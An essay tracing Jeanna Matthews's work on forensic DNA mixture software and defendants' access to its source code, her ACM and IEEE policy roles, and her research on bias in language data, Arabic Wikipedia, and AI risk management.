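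Two of these settings, the drop-out rate and theta, were tested separately in LRmix. A higher drop-out rate makes it easier to attribute a missing allele to a failed test, which raises the suspect's ratio. Theta allows for people in the same population sharing alleles through common ancestry. A higher theta makes a chance resemblance more likely and lowers the ratio. Changing either setting could move the average ratio for true contributors from one side of 1 to the other.

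The 2020 paper also identifies theta as a possible source of racial bias. If a lab picks a value suited to a genetically diverse population, the software may falsely include people from a small, close-knit one. Brooklyn prosecutors had used an FST ratio of 133 against a Hasidic man accused of joining a gang assault, and his lawyer planned to argue that the lab had never tested FST on such an insular community. The paper did not measure error rates by group, which would have been nearly impossible because the lab had removed the donors' race from the data. *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis* (2024) later reported lower accuracy for groups with less genetic diversity, as one would expect from the argument about theta.

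Two programs can disagree without either being wrong. A likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, even for a mixture made in a laboratory, because it depends on the model and the information it uses. FST and LRmix use information about which alleles are present, while EuroForMix also uses the strength of each signal. Matthews and her co-authors accepted this in 2019. Tests can measure how often a program gives known contributors a ratio below 1 or other people a ratio above 1. The 2020 paper mainly reports averages, so it does not establish which program is most accurate.

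I think the objection leaves most of the practical case standing, however.

A jury usually hears one number from one program. If another program that courts also trust would give a very different number, or if the number depends on a setting the analyst had to guess, the jury should know. In one New York case, TrueAllele, a commercial program, gave a ratio in the trillions against the defendant having contributed, while STRmix gave 666, which the lab classed as uninformative. NIST's *Examining performance and likelihood ratios* likewise suggests using a second program as an extra check. The objection also does not apply to the 2019 test, which compared FST with itself.

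Matthews and colleagues wanted labs to compare several programs routinely on real cases, standards agencies to define common settings and file formats, and courts to hear how a result would change under other settings. They argued that public buyers should favour vendors who disclose their code, test results and bug records, and that contracts should not forbid outside testing. They also called for rewards for testers who find flaws, since developers who validate their own product tend to try to show that it works. As with the Xen replication, the group published its scripts and results so that others could repeat the work.

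### The argument over source code

Lacambra, Matthews and Walsh had made the legal case for access earlier, in *Opening the Black Box*, a May 2018 article for *The Champion*, the magazine of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They argued that the constitutional rights to due process and to confront prosecution evidence cover the code that produced the evidence. In their view, courts should not require defendants to show first that the code matters to their case, because that shifts the burden of proof onto the defense. They also argued that if the prosecution will not disclose the code, the judge should exclude the result.

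Vendors say their code is a trade secret. Lacambra and her co-authors replied that civil courts routinely make companies show their code to a direct competitor's experts under a protective order. They argued that a person facing prison should not get less access than a company suing over money, and that a defence expert is less likely than a competitor to misuse the code. This argument seems right, but the article was less careful about FST. It described FST's hidden function as "tending to overestimate the likelihood of guilt", which the team's count a year later did not show.

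Vendors also say that nobody needs the code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, pointed to more than 35 validation studies, none of which used the code. Stephanie Davis Elson, a New Jersey prosecutor, argued in a 2021 brief that testing, not code review, had uncovered the problems in FST and STRmix. That may be true of the error the New York lab found in 2011. But Adams found the data-dropping function by reading the code, and Matthews's team could measure the function's effect only because they could switch it off.

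Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* that reading code reveals little about how often a program errs. They want the defence to choose test samples that resemble the case at hand. They also note that the chief executive of Cybergenetics co-wrote seven of the eight TrueAllele validation studies in one review and was thanked for guidance in the eighth.

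### *United States v. Ellis* and later cases

*United States v. Ellis* was the first federal case in which a court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. Matthews was one of the defence experts, and in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (2022) she explained to defence lawyers why the order was not enough. The experts got two computers. On one they could run TrueAllele but not see inside it, which she compared to having a car with its hood locked. The other held the source code, but some files and many supporting components were missing, the folder structure was gone, and there were no instructions for assembling a working program. She compared this to a heap of parts from a dismantled car.

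The prosecution said the experts could test individual functions, or run public data through the working copy. Matthews answered that public data might never trigger an error specific to Ellis's sample, and that nobody could confirm the working copy came from the code on the other machine. She wanted to follow the program step by step as it processed his data. The prosecution objected that letting the experts build a working version would put the company's intellectual property at risk, but did not explain how this was riskier than letting them read the code.

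In the same handout, Matthews listed the 2019 ruling in *United States v. Gissantaner*, which excluded STRmix evidence, as an example of the Brown grant's impact. An appeals court had reversed it in 2021. In New York, Dwyer excluded FST evidence in 2015 and again in 2017, but in his 2019 opinion he conceded that most trial judges had disagreed and that his earlier ruling was "essentially a dead letter".

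New York courts ask whether a method is generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. At a National Academies workshop in March 2024, Matthews argued that this community should include software engineers. According to Clarkson University's *Professor Speaks at National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine Workshop* (2024), she also said that developers of forensic software do not have to follow standard software engineering practices, but should.

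Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill in 2019, 2021 and 2024 to stop vendors from using trade secrets to withhold evidence from defendants, but Congress did not pass it. NIST's 2021 draft review of DNA mixture methods found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods are.

Access to code still depends largely on the judge, and defendants continue to contest the results. In 2023 a man charged with a 1980 killing challenged FST evidence in a New York state case, *People v Burrus*. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, partly because of gaps in the lab's capabilities. Most of these programs assume that contributors are unrelated, a weakness that Matthews's team had pointed out in 2019. The government appealed, and the Legal Aid Society and two associations of defence lawyers filed a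 brief supporting the ruling (NACDL, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*).

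## Policy offices, later research and public views, 2019 to 2026

While the DNA studies continued, Matthews took on several advisory posts on automated decisions more generally. Clarkson promoted her to full professor in May 2020, according to *Press*, Clarkson University's list of news coverage about her. Her Clarkson home page lists courses on computing ethics and on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, as well as her older courses on operating systems and networking.

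### The advisory posts

In September 2019, ACM created the Technology Policy Council to coordinate its policy work worldwide and placed its US and European committees under the council. Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019) lists her among ten founding members, along with Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and Latanya Sweeney of Harvard. The council publishes short technical bulletins for policymakers and issues statements of principle.

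Members of the US Technology Policy Committee, formerly USACM, brief American government officials, testify, and comment on proposed policies. Matthews chaired its subcommittee on AI and algorithms from 2019 to 2020 and then co-chaired it until 2025, according to ACM's volunteer record.

IEEE-USA, the American arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also campaigns for particular policies. Matthews became vice chair of its AI Policy Committee in February 2021 and later chaired it. By April 2026 Clarkson University was describing the chairmanship in the past tense. The committee publishes position statements, which IEEE-USA's staff use in their advocacy. *Privacy, Equity, and Justice in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), one of these statements, called for changes to federal law, including a clear framework for who owns data. The statements represent a consensus of IEEE's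 American members, so they are weak evidence of Matthews's own views.

Her government work was also advisory. In 2022 she was on a team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developing a framework for managing AI risks. From 2023 to 2025 she sat on the advisory committee for the National Science Foundation's computing directorate, which funds academic computer science research. Such a committee can comment on the directorate's priorities but does not award its grants.

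Matthews became vice chair of ACM's Technology Policy Council in 2024 and its co-chair, with Virginia Dignum, for 2025–26. The July 2026 issue of Communications of the ACM still listed both as chairs. But the same page named ACM's outgoing president, whose successor took office on July 1, according to Knowledgespeak's *ACM elects Elisa Bertino as President, announces new leadership team* (2026), so the listing does not show whether Matthews stayed on for another term. She also co-chaired the magazine's opinion section.

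### The 2022 principles

In October 2022 the council released its Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems. The US and European committees wrote it together, and Matthews was one of two lead authors, according to Clarkson University (2022). The statement has nine principles, several of which clearly derive from the 2017 text.

| 2022 principle | Nearest principle in 2017 |
|---|---|
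| Legitimacy and competency | None |
| Minimizing harm | Awareness; validation and testing |
| Security and privacy | None |
| Transparency | Data provenance |
| Interpretability and explainability | Explanation |
| Maintainability | None |
| Contestability and auditability | Access and redress; auditability |
| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability |
| Limiting environmental impacts | None |

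In her interview with ACM, Matthews named legitimacy, competency, minimizing harm and environmental impact as the additions. Minimizing harm is the least new of the four, because USACM had already asked institutions to test for discriminatory harm. Under the environmental principle, builders should estimate the carbon emissions from training and running a system, and keep them reasonable for the accuracy the task needs. For example, a slightly better film recommendation would not justify using ten times the electricity, but a better cancer diagnosis might.

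The legitimacy and competency principle changes more. It requires the people who build a system to have the authority to build it, expertise in the field where others will use it, and a scientific basis for that use. The people the system affects should also regard it as legitimate.

Suppose a school district buys a program that predicts from pupils' photographs which of them will misbehave. The vendor tests it on 1,000 pupils the school once suspended and 1,000 it never suspended, and the program classifies 85 percent of them correctly. That score would pass many accuracy tests, but it measures only how well the program matches the school's own records. If teachers suspended some pupils more readily than others for the same behaviour, a program could score well by learning whom teachers tend to punish. There is no scientific basis for predicting a child's conduct from a photograph, and a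 score of 95 percent on the same records would not provide one.

The 2017 principles might have led the district to check whether the program made more errors for black pupils than for white ones. If the error rates had been equal, parents would have had much less to object to. But under the legitimacy principle, they could still argue that the school should not use the program at all.

Parents, teachers and the vendor may disagree about whether a system is legitimate, and ACM gave nobody the job of settling such disputes. The part of the principle about scientific basis is probably more useful in practice than the part about social acceptance, because a scientific basis is easier to check.

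Matthews said the aim was to get designers to produce enough evidence of "legitimacy and reliability" that users need not place "blind trust" in a system, and to collect and share that evidence throughout the system's life. The 2017 audit principle could help only people who already suspected harm, but requiring an employer to have evidence before using a program would also protect people who suspected nothing. This requirement also puts the burden of proof on the people who rely on the program, as Matthews and her co-authors had wanted in the argument over DNA software.

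The principles have an effect only if people choose to follow them. Matthews said in February 2023 that people were already using the new statement much as they had used the first, but she gave no examples. James Larus, editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, wrote in July 2026 that ACM rarely takes positions on important topics, that the few it had published "have not influenced public debates", and that he had not seen its name in the recent debates about the future of AI. Both could be right, since legislators' staff can work from a text that the public never hears about. But Larus's complaint is a good reason not to judge the statement by ACM's size.

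### Bias in data and language

Matthews had tested finished programs in the DNA studies, but much of her research from 2019 on concerned the data from which programs learn. She wrote *Managing Bias in AI* (2019) with Nisha Talagala and Drew Roselli, her co-author on the 1997 file-system paper. They proposed procedures that companies could use against three kinds of bias.

The first kind of bias arises when a company turns its goal into something a program can calculate. An employer who wants good workers might train a program to find people who stay a long time, though they are not necessarily good workers. The second kind comes from the mix of training examples, for instance when few of them describe women. The third comes from individual examples, such as a performance review by a prejudiced manager. Collecting more data may correct the mix, but it does not fix a badly chosen goal. The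 paper recommends procedures but reports no experiment, so it does not show how much bias they would remove.

Matthews and her students then tried to measure bias in language data. Many language programs represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which they learn from the company the word keeps. If "nurse" tends to appear in the same contexts as "she", the two lists become similar. Researchers can find the direction in these numbers that separates masculine from feminine words, and then measure how far words for professions lean along it:

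direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)| over all the profession words w

Here g is the gender direction. The cosine is 0 for a word that leans neither way, and 1 or −1 for a word that lies entirely along that direction. If "nurse" scores 0.3, "engineer" −0.2 and "dentist" 0.1, the direct bias is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.2.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora* (2020) used this measure to compare a widely used Google language model with versions trained further on other texts. The version trained on toxic comments showed about as much bias as the original model, while the version trained on comments labelled by gender showed significantly more. The first result is less surprising given that the measure covers links between jobs and gender, since a text can be full of hostility to women without linking particular jobs to either sex. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of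 training text matters, but a text with a low score may still be unsafe to use.

The measure also assumes the text is in English, where "nurse" has one form for both sexes. Spanish uses *enfermero* for a man and *enfermera* for a woman. For *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages* (2021), a team that included speakers of nine languages, from Chinese to Wolof, adapted the measure and applied it to Wikipedia in each. They found that the standard tools for processing text worked much less well, or didn't exist, for many of the languages. This is probably more important than the bias scores, which are hard to compare because the languages' grammars differ so much.

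### Wikipedia without Wikipedians

The work on Arabic began with a related problem. Language researchers often use Wikipedia as a sample of how people write, but people did not write all of it. In template translation, a program takes a fixed sentence, such as "X is a footballer from Y, born in Z", fills in the blanks from English material, and publishes the result as a new article. One person can create thousands of articles this way. Most of the Egyptian Arabic edition's growth came from this kind of automation, so it became very large but contained little writing by Egyptians.

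In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing* (2023), Matthews and her co-authors studied how unrepresentative text affects the language models trained on it. They compared three Arabic Wikipedia editions. The Moroccan one is small but mostly written by people, the Egyptian one is large but mostly generated automatically, and the one in Modern Standard Arabic is large and more representative. They trained models on each edition and tested them by having them complete analogies and fill in missing words about Arab countries. Good results required text that was both plentiful and written by people, and adding automatically generated articles could make a model worse.

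The study compared only three editions, which differ in dialect and subject matter as well as in who wrote them, so automation may not explain the whole difference. The results still undermine the assumption that a larger Wikipedia is always better training data.

For a 2024 paper on the Egyptian edition, the team trained classifiers to recognize template translations from information about each article, such as its length and editing history, and put the best one online as a free tool. This approach avoids judging the language itself, but it identifies only how someone made an article, so a flagged article may still contain correct sentences.

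Another 2024 paper, on Arabic text classifiers, was closer to Matthews's security work. The researchers replaced words with synonyms to see whether a classifier would change its answer even though the meaning stayed the same.

### From Twitter to Parler

Matthews continued to study social media. *Political Polarization and Platform Migration* (2021) compared how members of Congress used Twitter and Parler, a rival network that promised lighter moderation and attracted many conservatives in 2020. The team happened to be collecting data in the months before and after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

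Matthews told ACM that political groups, already known to have different facts, also had different criteria for what counts as a fact, because each platform had its own rules for fact-checking and moderation. She said the groups increasingly did not argue in the same place. The data bear most directly on this last point. Politicians' accounts can show who opened a second channel and how they used it, but they are much weaker evidence of what ordinary users believed or how far the move itself deepened the division.

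### Scoring companies on AI risk

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) returned to the gap between principles and practice. NIST had published its AI risk framework in January 2023, after the work in which Matthews took part. The framework is voluntary and sets out what an organization should do under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Matthews and her co-authors thought most companies were far behind it, and worried that a company could adopt a few of the practices and use them to make harmful products look responsible.

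They proposed a maturity model, a method for grading how fully an organization carries out a set of practices. Evaluators work through a questionnaire based on the framework and score the answers. Suppose a bank tests its loan program for bias once, before launch, while a competitor repeats the test every quarter and records what it changed as a result. Both can truthfully say they test for bias, but the competitor should score higher.

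The model usefully makes vague claims easier to compare. But if a company fills in the questionnaire itself, the model has the same weakness as the self-driving-car safety plans that Matthews criticized in 2018. The scores also measure procedures, and the paper does not test whether companies with high scores harm fewer people.

### Public statements

Matthews has mostly spoken in public about systems already in use. In her June 2020 article for The Conversation, *How Fake Accounts Constantly Manipulate What You See on Social Media*, she discussed how fake accounts distort political debate. She advised readers to notice which positions trolls push and to ask why those positions might be good for Russian trolls but bad for their own families. Asking this can prompt useful suspicion, but it cannot show that a position is wrong, since trolls sometimes promote views that people hold for good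 reasons. She also advised people to use social media sparingly, "like any other addictive, toxic substance", and to spend more time talking with people in real life.

In 2021 Matthews co-wrote *Towards Intellectual Freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community*, after Google dismissed the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued for protecting researchers who criticize their employers. Such protection also matters for auditing, because employees can often see data and test results that outsiders cannot.

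By February 2023 she was asking more of institutions than of individual users. She told ACM that getting the benefits of computing without the harms would take law, regulation, professional codes of conduct and independent auditing. She said companies often present innovations as good for everyone, despite substantial evidence that the harms are uneven and may fall hardest on already marginalized groups. She remained hopeful about what computing could do, but thought that cutting costs and avoiding oversight were "too often the norm".

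Her comments on generative AI have been about teaching. In May 2024 she told IEEE Spectrum that it can "short-circuit the learning process" of students who rely on it too much. She wanted students to be sceptical of what the tools produce and to take responsibility for checking it, but she did not propose keeping the tools out of programming courses.
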